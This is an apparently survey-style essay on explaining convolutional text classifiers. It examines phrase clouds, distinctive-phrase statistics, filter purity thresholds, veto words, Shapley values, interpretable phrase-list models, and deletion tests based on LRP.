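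Business and Science & Technology seem to share the phrase "the company" and to be hard to separate. BERT classified almost all of a group of 139 items as Business, although 94% of them were labelled Science & Technology. The three excerpts that Wang and colleagues print are about a Google search tool, a handheld computer from PalmOne, and Intel's profits. Wang and colleagues suggest that some of the items are mislabelled, which seems plausible for a report on quarterly earnings. None of the excerpts contains "the company", so the classes may be hard to separate for reasons other than the shared phrase.

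Two classes can share a phrase in their clouds even if the classifier never confuses them. Suppose every Business text contains one of forty phrases that never occur in Science & Technology, and each phrase occurs in about 48 texts. A classifier could then separate the classes perfectly, but "the company", which occurs in 300 Business texts and 200 Science & Technology texts, could still be the largest phrase in both clouds.

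A model can confuse two classes even when their clouds share no phrases, and the 45 Business items that BERT classified as World are probably an example. Wang and colleagues print three of them, about the British grocer Tesco, a Nigerian claim against Shell, and cocoa farmers in the Ivory Coast. They suggest that the model may classify any text that names a country as World. The three items name different countries, and such names could together cause dozens of errors even if no single name is frequent enough to appear in a cloud.

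Inconsistent labels have a similar effect. In Hugging Face's *ag news*, a report of the Dodgers beating the Giants at baseball is labelled World. A classifier that recognises baseball will probably choose Sports, which counts as an error. Reading the misclassified items would reveal the cause, but redrawing the clouds would not.

Sports and Science & Technology fit the bottom right of the table, since their clouds share no phrase and BERT rarely confused the two. This is unsurprising because team names and scores seldom occur in articles about software. Counting bigrams would probably have led to the same prediction without any network.

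### Where the list ends

Whether two clouds share a phrase also depends on how many phrases each one shows. Suppose "the company" ranks second for Business and eighth for Science & Technology. It would appear in both clouds if each showed its top ten phrases, but only in the Business cloud if each showed its top five. If each showed ten thousand, every pair of classes would share many phrases, including "in the" and "of the".

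A cut-off by font size can hide a phrase that two classes share. If a program scales each cloud to its own largest phrase and leaves out anything below a tenth of that size, a phrase that the filters select 50 times will appear in a cloud whose largest phrase has 200 selections, but not in one whose largest phrase has 600. If "in Iraq" were very frequent in World items, it could push another phrase out of the World cloud and remove an overlap with Business, even though that other phrase was equally frequent in both classes.

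Something like this may have happened with "NEW YORK". Liu and colleagues mention it for World and Science & Technology but not for Business. But it also occurs in Business items, including one about oil prices and the stock market that *Deconstructing In-Context Learning* (2024) uses as an example. So World and Business may share the phrase in the data even though the clouds don't show this. Counting shared phrases at several list lengths, such as 10, 50 and 200, would show whether an overlap depends on the cut-off.

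### "NEW YORK" as a dateline

The capitalised "NEW YORK" in the World cloud is probably a dateline, and it may be one in other classes too. The Business item about oil and stocks opens with "NEW YORK (Reuters) -". Science & Technology items in *ag news* also have datelines, such as "CARSON CITY, Nev. (AP)" in one about voting machines and "LISBON" in one about Microsoft. "NEW YORK" therefore most likely entered the Science & Technology cloud the same way. An item about an Intel chip mentions "New York" in ordinary letters, but that would not count towards the capitalised phrase.

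If so, World and Science & Technology share "NEW YORK" because news agencies file reports on both from the same city, not because the subjects are similar. The dateline could still be weak evidence for World if agencies file more World reports than Science & Technology reports from New York. But the shared phrase is no reason to think that the two subjects are hard to tell apart.

A researcher could easily check this by counting how often "NEW YORK" comes directly before an agency name or a dash in each class, then removing the datelines and redrawing the clouds. If the phrase disappears from both clouds, the overlap came from the dateline format.

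"The company" is a different case. Reporters use it for a firm they have already named. In *ag news*, "the company said" ends both a Science & Technology item about a Sony computer and a Business item about Deutsche Bank. The classes share the phrase because their subjects really do overlap, since both report on firms. But it fits a bank as well as a computer maker, so it doesn't help much in telling the classes apart.

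### Statistics for distinctive phrases

To show what separates two classes, it is better to rank phrases by how differently the classes use them. Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008), in *Fightin' Words*, compared several ways of doing this on speeches about abortion in the US Senate. Differences in raw counts or in proportions put common words such as "the" and "of" near the top. Ratios favor rare words, because a few chance occurrences can produce a huge ratio. For example, the odds that a Republican would use "April" were 7.4 times those for a Democrat, compared with 5.4 times for forms of "baby".

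Monroe and colleagues argue that the popular fix of removing common words beforehand misdiagnoses the problem. These words top the lists because they are frequent, and some of them matter. For example, a standard list of words to remove would include "her", which has obvious political content in a debate about abortion.

They recommend calculating the difference in log-odds with a prior, and dividing it by its uncertainty. For a phrase that occurs y_A times among the n_A phrases of class A, and y_B times among the n_B phrases of class B, the difference is

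δ = ln[(y_A + α) / (n_A + α_0 − y_A − α)] − ln[(y_B + α) / (n_B + α_0 − y_B − α)]

Here α is the prior count, a number of imaginary occurrences added to each class, and α_0 is the sum of the prior counts for all phrases. This prevents a phrase that is absent from one class from getting an infinite score. The variance of δ is roughly

σ² ≈ 1/(y_A + α) + 1/(y_B + α)

and the phrases are ranked by z = δ/σ. A large z means that the difference is large compared with what chance could easily produce.

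The choice of prior can change the ranking. Suppose that in the invented example each class contains 80,000 bigrams and each phrase occurs at most once per text. With a prior count of 0.5 for every phrase, "oil prices" has a δ of 3.70 and "the company" only 0.41. But their z-scores are almost equal, at about 4.5, because the δ for "oil prices" relies on a single Science & Technology text.

Monroe and colleagues prefer a prior that reflects how common each word is in general. Suppose each phrase's prior count is a tenth of its combined count in the two classes, giving 50 for "the company" and 6.1 for "oil prices". The z-scores are then 4.1 and 5.7, so "oil prices" ranks higher. On the Senate speeches, a prior of this type replaced "the" and "of" in the Republican list with words such as "infant" and "brutal".

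A ranking by z still gives every phrase a score, so the researcher has to decide where to stop. Monroe and colleagues suggest using a Laplace prior instead, which sets most differences to exactly zero. They tested it on speeches congratulating sports teams, where the two parties should hardly differ, and only a handful of words kept a difference, each of them small. A useful similar check for phrase clouds would be to divide the Business texts into two random halves and count the "distinctive" phrases the method finds.

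Horn, Arras and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring text datasets by visualizing relevant words*, propose a score designed for word clouds with several classes. Let TPR be the share of texts in the target class that contain a phrase. FPR is the average of the corresponding shares for the other classes, plus their standard deviation. The score is the mean of two parts:

difference = max(TPR − FPR, 0)

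quotient = (min(max(TPR / max(FPR, ε), 1), 4) − 1) / 3

The small number ε prevents division by zero. The quotient is 0 when the phrase's rate in the target class is no higher than the FPR, and reaches its maximum of 1 when that rate is four times the FPR.

When Business is compared with Science & Technology alone, "the company" has a difference of 0.053 and a quotient of 0.17, which gives it a score of 0.11. "Oil prices" has a smaller difference, 0.031, but a quotient of 1, so it scores 0.52. In the Science & Technology cloud, "the company" scores zero, so it disappears.

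This score has its own weaknesses. Because the quotient is capped at four, a phrase in 60 Business texts and 15 Science & Technology texts scores 0.51, almost as much as "oil prices". A phrase in only four Business texts and one Science & Technology text scores 0.50, unless ε is large enough to lower the score. With four classes, two can still share a phrase. A phrase that occurs in 15% of the texts in each of two classes and in none elsewhere scores about 0.06 for both.

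When comparing only two classes, both methods assign each phrase to at most one class, so no phrase can appear in both lists. This makes the lists more informative about how the classes differ, but readers can't use shared phrases to infer that the classifier confuses the two.

### Differences in contribution

Word counts describe the articles, but the network may use phrases in ways that don't match those counts. If the last layer is linear, we can rank phrases by how much more they contribute to one class than to the other. Averaging this difference over the texts where the filters select a phrase gives the phrase's typical effect on which of the two classes is predicted.

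Without the subtraction, a word can rank high for a class it does little to distinguish. Horn and colleagues trained a linear classifier to sort paragraphs from research papers by type of cancer. They then ranked words for lung cancer by multiplying each word's value by its weight and adding up the results. "Patients" appears often in such papers but does little to distinguish lung cancer from other cancers. It still ranked fairly high because its high value made up for its low weight. Subtracting its contribution to another cancer type would lower its rank if the classifier gave it a similar weight there.

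Liu and colleagues' network has three layers after the pooling, so one would have to apply an attribution method to the difference between the two class scores. The average could also be misleading. If "the company" pushes half of the texts it appears in strongly towards Business and the other half equally strongly towards Science & Technology, its average is zero, although it affects every text. The spread of the differences should therefore appear next to the average.

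### Masking the shared phrase

Masking a shared phrase and counting how many classifications change tests directly whether the phrase causes confusion. Before doing that, it helps to count how many of the confused texts contain it. Suppose the network confuses Business with Science & Technology in 400 of the 3,800 texts in the invented example. "The company" occurs in 500 texts, or 13%, so we would expect it in about 53 of the 400 even if it had nothing to do with the errors. If it occurs in 60, that is little more than we would expect by chance, and masking it can't change the other 340 errors.

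For the 500 texts with the phrase, the researcher replaces both words with blank pictures and runs the network again. Deleting the words would be a less clean test because it would move all later words forward, and this network pools over short stretches of text. The test has to include texts that the network had classified correctly, since masking may create new errors. If 8 of the 60 errors disappear and 10 new ones appear, the total rises from 400 to 402, and the shared phrase was slightly helpful overall. If 45 disappear and 3 appear, the phrase caused a noticeable part of the confusion.

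The direction of the changes also matters. At odds of 1.5 to 1, "the company" should favour Business, so masking it should mainly correct Science & Technology texts that the network had misclassified as Business. It may also cause some Business texts to be misclassified as Science & Technology. Masking a different bigram in the same 500 texts provides a comparison, because some texts are so close to the boundary that almost any change will alter their classification.

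## Analysis of trained filters: thresholds, word positions and mixed patterns

Masking shows what one phrase does in the texts that contain it. Researchers can also study a classifier's trained weights to learn what each filter responds to and which of the selected phrases carry information. Jacovi and colleagues did this for networks with global max-pooling and a linear output layer. They trained the networks to classify reviews as positive or negative on three datasets: MR, with about 10,000 short film reviews; Elec, with 225,000 Amazon reviews of electronics; and Yelp, with almost 600,000 reviews of businesses. The networks have 10 or 50 filters, which are two to four words wide.

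### Phrases that win by default

Every filter has to select something from every text, so some phrases are selected only by default. One of the paper's examples is a review that reads, after its first few words, "fits perfectly . very well made . nice looking and offers good protection". A network with ten trigram filters, six of which support the negative class, classified it as positive. The table shows five of the ten selections.

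| Filter | Class it supports | Selected trigram | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | positive | . very well | 5.78 |
| 9 | positive | perfectly . very | 4.57 |
| 7 | negative | fits perfectly . | 2.10 |
| 8 | negative | . very well | 1.41 |
| 4 | negative | looking and offers | 1.22 |

Filters 1 and 8 selected the same trigram, "fits perfectly .", but support opposite classes. The ReLU keeps the 1.41 because it is positive. An explanation that lists every selected phrase would therefore present this trigram as evidence that the reviewer disliked the product.

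### Purity and thresholds

To separate these accidental selections from deliberate ones, Jacovi and colleagues look for a threshold for each filter. They first assign the filter to the class for which it has the largest output weight. They then run many texts through the network and record two things for each: the filter's pooled value, and whether the network predicted the filter's class. The purity of filter f at threshold t is

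purity(f, t) = (texts with p_f ≥ t that the network assigns to the filter's class) / (all texts with p_f ≥ t)

The filter's threshold is the lowest t at which the purity is high enough. Jacovi and colleagues found that 0.75 works well. Suppose a positive filter has the following pooled values in eight reviews (the numbers are invented):

| Pooled value | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 3.4 | 4.1 | 5.0 |
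|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | neg. | pos. | neg. | neg. | pos. | neg. | pos. | pos. |

At t = 2.3, three of the five remaining reviews are positive, so the purity is 0.6. At t = 2.9, three of four are positive, so the purity is 0.75. No lower threshold reaches 0.75, so the threshold is 2.9 and the four selections below it count as accidental.

To test the thresholds, Jacovi and colleagues replaced the ReLU with a function that sets every pooled value below its filter's threshold to zero. On MR, with a purity of 0.75, this removed about 44% of the pooled values, and accuracy rose slightly. They report similar results on Elec. So a list of all selected phrases includes many that the network doesn't need to maintain its accuracy.

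The 44% is a share of pooled values, although the paper also applies it to phrases. A phrase selected by three filters stays in the explanation even if it passes only one filter's threshold, so the share of distinct phrases removed may be smaller. Individual predictions may also have changed even though accuracy didn't, with some reviews becoming wrong while others became right. Removing a random 44% of the values would have been a useful comparison, because a network with redundant filters might keep its accuracy then too.

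Purity measures how often a filter's high values coincide with a prediction, not whether they cause it. A filter with nearly equal output weights across classes can still have high purity if its phrases occur in reviews that other filters classify. Jacovi and colleagues write that they use this correlation because they can't directly measure which values influence the decision. With a linear last layer, however, a filter's contributions show this influence exactly. The purity test therefore supports ignoring phrases below the threshold, but it doesn't show how much the phrases above it matter.

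One MR filter reached a purity of 0.75 only at a threshold that removed 99.99% of its activations. In a collection of 10,000 reviews, that leaves about one. A single review gives a purity of 1 if its prediction matches the filter's class, so purity means little unless we also know what share of texts passes the threshold. Removing this filter did not reduce the network's accuracy. A cloud of its top phrases would still have been as large as any other filter's, and readers would probably have found some pattern in it.

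### A score for each word position

As in Johnson and Zhang's network, an activation is a sum with one score for each word. Here the score is the dot product of the word's vector with the filter's weights for that position. Jacovi and colleagues print these scores separately. They also searched the vocabulary for the word with the highest score in each position. Joining these words gives the highest-scoring trigram that is possible, whether or not anyone would write it. These are three filters from an Elec network:

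| Top trigram in the reviews | Score of each word | Sum | Best possible trigram | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| poorly designed junk | 5.47, 0.97, 0.87 | 7.31 | poorly displaying landfill | 10.28 |
| still working perfect | 1.58, 1.22, 3.62 | 6.42 | saves delight invaluable | 9.00 |
| a mediocre product | 0.35, 3.11, 3.45 | 6.91 | began mediocre product | 8.42 |

The word scores can differ from what a reader would guess. In the first trigram, three-quarters of the activation comes from "poorly", while "junk" adds only 0.87 even though it seems to be the harshest word. In the third, "product" adds more than "mediocre".

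On average, the top trigram in the reviews scores about 30% less than the best possible trigram. Jacovi and colleagues take this gap as a sign that filters do more than detect one kind of phrase. The gap alone is weak evidence for that, because the best words for the three positions rarely occur next to each other, so even a filter with random weights would have a gap.

Lists of a filter's top words for each position are unreliable. For the filter behind "still working perfect", the second-best word in first position is "crt", a type of screen, and "england" is among the top words in third position. Neither appears in the filter's top trigrams. Jacovi and colleagues explain that max-pooling rarely selects a trigram with "crt" in first position, so the word can have a high score without consequence. Training adjusts a filter through the n-grams that max-pooling selects, so it does little to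 lower such a score. The researchers add that inserting odd word combinations into a text could push activations above their normal range and perhaps change the classification, but they leave this for future work.

### Several patterns in one filter

If a filter responds to one kind of phrase, the scores should be spread across the words in roughly the same way in each phrase. Jacovi and colleagues tested this by taking the n-grams that pass a filter's threshold, treating each one's word scores as a point, and grouping the points. They used mean shift clustering, which repeatedly moves each point towards the densest region nearby and groups points that end up in the same place. This method doesn't require choosing the number of groups in advance.

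For one positive filter from the Yelp network, this produced two groups, with 83% and 17% of the n-grams:

| Trigram | First word | Second word | Third word | Sum | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| was super intriguing | 1.01 | 3.16 | 5.84 | 10.01 | 83% |
| am so grateful | 2.59 | 3.27 | 4.07 | 9.93 | 83% |
| go wrong bringing | 3.97 | 4.12 | 1.81 | 9.90 | 17% |
| go wrong when | 3.97 | 4.12 | −0.40 | 7.69 | 17% |

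In the larger group, the scores typically rise from the first word to the third, as in an intensifier followed by praise. In the smaller group, the first two words account for almost all of the activation.

"Go wrong" appears in a positive filter because Yelp reviewers overwhelmingly use it in phrases such as "can't go wrong" and "won't go wrong". The filter can therefore score "go wrong" as praise without the negation, which usually comes just before the trigram. This works well on Yelp, but in "things go wrong when it gets busy", the trigram "go wrong when" gets the same 7.69, so the filter scores a complaint as praise. A reader who sees "go wrong when" in the cloud has to look it up in the reviews to find out whether the filter is faulty or has learned a habit of the reviewers.

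A short list of top phrases can also misrepresent the relative sizes of the groups. "Go wrong bringing" scores nearly as high as the best phrases of the larger group, so the two patterns might take up equal space in a list of ten. In another filter, the smaller group might have slightly lower activations and not appear in the list at all.

Jacovi and colleagues group phrases by their scores, so phrases with unrelated meanings end up together if their scores are distributed in the same way. They warn in the notes to their published code that "clustering is not an exact science". The result for the Yelp filter is still clear enough to show that one filter can mix patterns. Jacovi and colleagues write that filters often detect several distinct families of phrases, but they don't report how many of their filters split into groups. Researchers dispute a similar question about single neurons in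 language models.

### Words that veto a phrase

Some words lower an activation so much that the phrase fails the threshold. Jacovi and colleagues search for such cases by taking a filter's top n-grams and looking for low-scoring n-grams that differ from them in one word. They call the results negative n-grams. These come from a filter in an Elec network:

| Trigram | First word | Second word | Third word | Sum |
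|---|---|---|---|---|
| 'm really pleased | 2.59 | 1.86 | 5.05 | 9.50 |
| 'm not pleased | 2.59 | −3.40 | 5.05 | 4.24 |
| 'm really upset | 2.59 | 1.86 | −1.14 | 3.31 |
| is extremely useful | 2.30 | 3.24 | 3.96 | 9.50 |
| is not useful | 2.30 | −3.40 | 3.96 | 2.86 |

"Not" always scores −3.40 in second position, because the score depends only on the word and its position. In first position it scores −2.60, which brings "not very satisfied" down to 4.66.

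If the filter's threshold is 5, "'m not pleased" and "'m really upset" both fail, but for different reasons. Without the −3.40 for "not", "'m not pleased" would score 7.64 and pass, so "not" blocks it. "'m really upset" would score only 4.45 without the −1.14, so it fails mainly because it lacks a word like "pleased". The paper counts an n-gram as a veto if it fails the threshold but would pass without its negative word scores.

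A list of top phrases can't show a veto, because a word that scores −3.40 almost never appears in a top phrase. Suppose a second filter is identical except that "not" scores zero in second position. Its top phrases would be the same, with "'m really pleased" and "is extremely useful" still at 9.50. But "'m not pleased" would score 7.64 and "is not useful" 6.26, so the second filter would treat both as praise. Two classifiers with these filters could have identical phrase clouds but classify reviews that contain a negation differently.

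A veto works only within the filter's three-word window. In "not at all pleased", the trigram that ends in "pleased" is "at all pleased", which doesn't include "not". A veto also lowers only one activation, and the filter then selects whatever scores highest in the rest of the text. This doesn't count as evidence for the other class, so "'m not pleased" counts against the product only if a negative filter responds to it.

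Jacovi and colleagues don't report how many filters contain vetoes or how many predictions depend on them, and their published code doesn't search for negative n-grams. Other experiments suggest that combinations of words have a modest effect on accuracy in film reviews. *A Sensitivity Analysis of (and Practitioners' Guide to) Convolutional Neural Networks* (2015) reports an accuracy on MR of 77.9% for filters that read single words, 80.5% for trigram filters and 81.7% for filters seven words wide. Madasu and Rao (2019), in *Sequential Learning of Convolutional Features for Effective Text Classification*, shuffled the words of reviews from the same collection and found that accuracy fell only slightly. Vetoes and other effects of word order may thus, on balance, decide a few reviews in a hundred, and a cloud of top phrases could be badly misleading for those reviews.

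### Pooling the n-th highest value

Max-pooling and phrase clouds both rest on the idea that the highest activation marks the most important phrase. Madasu and Rao tested this by having their network pass on each filter's nth-highest activation instead of its highest. They used film reviews, questions sorted by type, and sentences labelled subjective or objective. Accuracy went up and down with no clear pattern as n increased. They concluded that the size of an activation has no apparent correlation with its importance for the task.

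The conclusion depends on whether they trained a new network for each n, which they don't state plainly. If they did, the filters could have adapted to the new rule during training. A network that receives only the third-highest activation will learn filters whose third-highest activation is informative. The result would then show that several pooling rules can work, but we would learn little from it about what the highest activation means in a network trained with ordinary max-pooling.

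Overlap between n-grams may also have helped. Each word in the middle of a text appears in five of the n-grams that a five-word filter processes. If "stupider" has a strong effect on the filter in every position, the five highest activations may all come from n-grams that contain it, so pooling the fourth highest would still pass on the same information.

Other tests of pooling favour the highest value. *A Sensitivity Analysis* compared global max-pooling, which keeps only each filter's highest activation, with keeping the 5, 10, 15 or 20 highest, and global max-pooling was consistently best. Averaging activations was much worse on the two datasets where it was tested. None of these tests dropped the highest value and kept the next one, so the results don't directly contradict Madasu and Rao. But if the highest activation were no more informative than the others, keeping 20 should have worked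 at least as well as keeping one.

A phrase can be important because it has a large effect on the class scores or because it helps classify the text correctly. Within one filter of a trained network with a linear last layer, a larger positive activation has a larger effect on the scores, regardless of the network's accuracy. The experiment addresses whether the phrase with the highest activation is also the most useful for correct classification. It may not be, because a network can give great weight to an unhelpful phrase.

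Madasu and Rao also counted how many filters selected each word in some misclassified film reviews, using filters that read one word at a time. In "it is also stupider", nearly half or more of the filters selected "is". They see this as a failure of max-pooling. But the sentence has only four words and every filter has to select one, so many of these selections may be accidental, with activations too low to matter. The count gives a selection with an activation of 0.3 the same weight as one with 6.0. Since all the examples are misclassified, they also don't show how the filters behave on correctly classified reviews.

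### Longer filter summaries

Jacovi and colleagues propose replacing the list of top phrases with a longer summary of each filter. The summary gives the filter's threshold, the class it supports, the purity, and the share of selections that pass the threshold. It then lists the groups of phrases, each with its top n-grams, their word scores and the negative n-grams close to them. For the Yelp filter, the summary would show that 17% of the phrases follow the "go wrong" pattern. For the Elec filter, it would include "'m not pleased" and the score of −3.40 that blocks it.

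Such summaries are manageable for ten filters. *A Sensitivity Analysis* recommends trying 100 to 600 filters for each width, so a network with three widths would have 300 to 1,800. Few people would read that many summaries, and Jacovi and colleagues don't test whether the summaries help readers understand the classifier. Purity is also harder to use in larger networks. Jacovi and colleagues note that when there are more filters, each one agrees less often with the final decision. A fixed purity threshold of 0.75 then removes more phrases, so they advise choosing the threshold separately for each model and dataset.

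With more than two classes, the method can discard useful filters. Suppose a news classifier has a filter for "the company" that supports Business and Science & Technology equally and counts against World and Sports. When the filter activates strongly, the network predicts each of the first two classes half the time. Its purity is therefore about 0.5 for either class, and the procedure would remove most of its activations, even though the filter helps rule out the other two classes. All the paper's experiments use two classes, and according to the code's notes, its author hasn't tested it extensively with more.

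The method also needs a linear output layer to assign each filter to a class. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *SHAP values for Explaining CNN-based Text Classification Models*, avoid this requirement by using Shapley values. The calculation for one text starts with typical pooled values for all filters and replaces them one at a time with the values from the text. A filter's Shapley value is the change in output when that filter's pooled value is replaced, averaged over all possible orders of replacement. Because there are so many orders, Zhao and colleagues estimate the average from a sample. They then assign each filter's Shapley value to the phrase it selected.

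In a test on Elec with 150 filters, the phrase "no problems" received the highest value, 1.19, in one positive review. In another, four filters selected "extremely pleased" and others selected overlapping phrases. No entry in the per-filter list exceeded 0.67, but merging the overlapping entries gave "am extremely pleased with" a total of 3.75. Per-filter lists can therefore make a phrase look much less important than it is.

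Some entries are odd, such as "complained", which counts as positive in a mixed review, with a value of 0.289. This may be because the method compares each pooled value with a typical one. With a linear last layer, a filter's Shapley value is its output weight times the difference between its pooled value and the average. For example, if a filter has a weight of −0.5 and an average pooled value of 2.0, and "complained" activates it at 1.4, the Shapley value is −0.5 × (1.4 − 2.0) = 0.3. The value is positive because the review contains nothing worse than "complained", but the list attributes it to the word itself.

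The network in this experiment has a linear last layer, so contributions could have been computed without Shapley values. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well the method works in networks with further nonlinear layers, where it would be most useful.

### Classifiers that consist of a phrase list

Another response is to build a classifier whose list of phrases is the whole model, so the list can't leave anything out. *Interpretable recognition of cognitive distortions in natural language texts* (Kolonin and Arinicheva, 2025) does this for ten habits of thought that therapists look for, such as mind reading and overgeneralisation. The model has a dictionary of n-grams for each habit, and each n-gram has a fixed weight. To score a text for a habit, a program multiplies the weight of each matching n-gram by the number of words in it and adds up the results. It then divides the total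 by the length of the text, rescales it, and reports the habit if the result exceeds a threshold.

The program can match phrases by convolution. A filter for "bad thing" has a weight of 1 for "bad" in first position, 1 for "thing" in second position and 0 for everything else. An exact match gives an activation of 2, and the program sets anything lower to zero. Each filter therefore responds to only one phrase, with no mixed patterns or accidental selections. Longer phrases take priority, so if "not a bad thing" is in a dictionary, the program ignores "bad thing" and "bad" inside it. This handles negation openly, but only for phrases in the dictionary. The best learned dictionaries contained no phrases longer than two words, so they could not include "not a bad thing".

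On 2,530 texts from real patients, the model reached an average F1 score of 0.38, compared with 0.32 for an earlier classifier built on a pre-trained language model. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of true cases that a model finds with the share of its detections that are correct. The labels limit how well any model can score, since two annotators agreed on the main type of distortion in only about a third of the texts they compared.

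Kolonin and Arinicheva inspected the learned dictionaries and removed about 90% of the entries as irrelevant, including "the bus" and "left leg". These phrases were certainly part of the model, because the dictionary is what the program uses, whereas in a phrase cloud they might have been a fault of the visualisation. The explanation was perfectly faithful, and it showed that most of what the model had learned was noise and made that noise easy to delete. The cleaned dictionaries, with phrases added from other sources, scored 0.58, but this figure is probably too high because some of the remaining entries came from models trained on the test texts.

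Singh, Askari and colleagues (2022), in *Augmenting Interpretable Models with LLMs during Training*, get better phrase weights from a language model. They use BERT to turn each n-gram separately into a vector, then train a single set of weights on the sum of these vectors. The weight of an n-gram is the dot product of its vector with the trained weights. They store the n-gram weights in a dictionary, so the classifier only has to look them up and add them. "Not very" gets a negative weight and "without resorting" a positive one. Because BERT can turn any phrase into a vector, the method also gives sensible weights to phrases that were not in the training data, such as "not very amusing".

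This classifier was 4 to 6 percentage points less accurate than BERT itself after training on the same task. On the film reviews of MR, it reached 81.6%, about the same as the 81.2% that *A Sensitivity Analysis* reports for a convolutional network with 300 filters. The two studies divided the reviews differently, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that an exact list can replace a convolutional classifier without losing accuracy. Readers still have to add up overlapping entries. In a version with bigrams, "not very good" contains both "not very" and "very good", and neither weight alone gives the effect of the whole phrase.

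Vetoes are easiest to see in a Tsetlin machine, a classifier made of rules that list words a text must contain and words it must not contain. Each matching rule votes for or against a class. An invented rule for positive reviews might require "pleased" and forbid "not". *LLM-Guided Semantic Bootstrapping for Interpretable Text Classification with Tsetlin Machines* (Gao, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) first trains a version without forbidden words because its rules are easier to read, for example "parliament" and "election" for a political topic. The words this version finds become extra inputs for a standard machine, whose rules can forbid words. In this system, each rule applies to the whole text, so "not" in the first sentence would block a rule about "pleased" in the last. The library *torchtsetlin* (2026) includes convolutional versions for sequences, which check their rules on one stretch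 at a time and could restrict a veto to nearby words.

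## Deletion and known-answer tests: does the decision depend on the listed phrases?

When a phrase list is the whole classifier, its decisions depend on the list by construction. For an ordinary convolutional network, someone has to test this, and the most direct way is to delete words and classify the text again. A deletion test usually has these steps:

1. Use an attribution method to score every word of each test text for one class.
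2. Delete the word with the highest score and classify the text again.
3. Continue down the ranking and record the accuracy after each deletion.
4. Repeat with other attribution methods, and with words deleted in random order.
5. Plot accuracy against the number of deleted words, with one curve for each order.

On texts that the network originally classified correctly, every accuracy curve starts at 100%, and the best ranking makes the curve fall most steeply. The random curve shows how much accuracy drops just because words are missing.

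Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016), in *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP*, applied this idea from research on images to a convolutional text classifier with 800 bigram filters, global max-pooling and a linear last layer. The model correctly classified 80.2% of the 7,532 test posts from 20 Newsgroups, a collection of posts from twenty internet discussion groups.

### Two ways to rank the words

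The researchers compared LRP with a simpler method called gradient sensitivity. In LRP, each unit divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they added to its value. If unit j has n inputs, input i adds

z_ij = x_i w_ij + b_j/n

where x_i is the input's value, w_ij is its weight, and b_j is the unit's bias, which LRP splits evenly. These amounts add up to z_j. If unit j has relevance R_j, input i receives

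R_ij = R_j × (z_ij + s_j/n) / (z_j + s_j)

Here s_j is 0.01 with the same sign as z_j, which prevents division by a number close to zero. At the max-pooling layer, the selected n-gram gets all of the filter's relevance. A word's relevance is the sum of the relevance assigned to each number in its vector.

In the invented text "the company unveiled new software", Science/Technology has a score of 2.4, of which Filter B contributes 2.0. Ignoring s_j, LRP assigns Filter B a relevance of 2.4 × 2.0/2.4 = 2.0 and passes it on to "new software". If "new" produces a quarter of the filter's activation and "software" the rest, "new" receives 0.5 and "software" 1.5. For Business, whose score is −0.6, Filter B receives −0.6 × (−1.0)/(−0.6) = −1.0. In this kind of network, LRP therefore reproduces each filter's contribution to the score, including its sign.

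Jiechieu Kameni and Tsopze (2020), in *Simplifying the explanation of deep neural networks with sufficient and necessary feature-sets*, warn that dividing an amount by the total gives the wrong sign when the total is negative, so they divide by the sum of the absolute amounts instead. The wrong sign remains if the calculation starts from a class probability, which is never negative. If it starts from the class score, as it does for Arras and colleagues, multiplying by the negative score corrects the sign.

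Gradient sensitivity is the squared length of the gradient of the class score with respect to a word's vector. It is never negative, so it can't separate words that support a class from words that count against it. In a network with one convolutional layer, it also leaves out much of what makes a word important, because any two words that the same filters selected in the same positions get the same value. The gradient for "software", for example, combines Filter B's output weight with the filter's weights for the second position.

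### Accuracy after deletion

Arras and colleagues deleted a word by setting its vector to zero. They removed up to 50 words from each of the 4,963 test posts with at least 100 words. Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016) repeated the test in a longer paper, *What is Relevant in a Text Document?*, on networks with one-, two- and three-word filters. They also added the deletion order in the last row of this table.

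| Posts | Words deleted first | With LRP | With gradient sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified correctly | Most relevant to the true class | Accuracy falls fastest | Falls faster than with random deletion |
| Misclassified | Least relevant to the true class | Accuracy rises most | Changes less than with random deletion |
| Misclassified | Most relevant to the wrongly predicted class | Accuracy rises most | Rises less than with LRP |

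Accuracy on misclassified posts starts at 0% and can only rise, so even random deletion will correct a few of them. Deletion guided by LRP corrects more than random deletion does, and general damage to the text can't explain the difference. LRP finds words that pushed the network towards the wrong class. Gradient sensitivity does poorly in the middle row because its lowest values are mostly zeros, which belong to words that no filter selected.

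LRP gives contributions in such a network, so these curves also support the contribution lists of Cheng and colleagues, whose only evidence for their procedure was case studies.

As words were deleted, accuracy fell more steeply in the networks with two- and three-word filters than in the one with single-word filters. Arras and colleagues see this as weak evidence that the wider filters use word combinations. But a steeper fall would be expected with wider filters anyway, because zeroing one word changes two bigrams or three trigrams and so affects more of the filter's outputs.

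### Top words of a network and of a linear classifier

The longer paper also lists the 30 most relevant words for three of the discussion groups. The researchers ran LRP for one group on all the test posts and kept the words with the highest values. They did the same for a linear classifier that uses word counts and has almost the same accuracy (80.1%).

The topics are easy to recognise from the bigram network's list. It begins with "spacecraft" (11.0) and "orbit" (10.8) for the space group, and with "symptoms" (7.3) and "treatments" (6.6) for the medical group. It also includes words that never occur in the training posts, because their vectors resemble those of words that do.

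The linear classifier's lists contain some odd entries. The names "pat", "henry" and "nicho", which rank 7th, 13th and 20th for space, are artefacts. In the training posts, 79% of the 201 occurrences of "henry" are in the space group, and "nicho" appears only there, in nine posts. "She" ranks 20th for medicine, mostly because one test post contains it 18 times.

Arras and colleagues conclude that the network is better at identifying relevant words. This is true of the lists, but the network may still use names. The ranking favours words with one very high value, so a name with a moderate effect in hundreds of posts might not appear. *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement* (Poerner, Roth and Schütze, 2018) gives a counterexample from the same collection, where LRP marks the surname "Kolstad" as evidence for the electronics group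 in a convolutional network. The name occurs 13 times in the collection, 11 of them in that group. Arras and colleagues had removed the posts' headers, which contain the senders' names, so their network had fewer chances to learn this kind of clue.

### Documents with a known answer

A deletion test can show that one ranking is better than another, but it doesn't establish which word should have come first. Known-answer tests use texts in which the researcher knows roughly where the evidence must be. Poerner and colleagues built such texts from Yelp reviews and 20 Newsgroups posts:

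1. Split the test texts into sentences and shuffle them.
2. Join ten sentences into a hybrid document and classify it.
3. Find the word that the attribution method considers most relevant to the predicted class.
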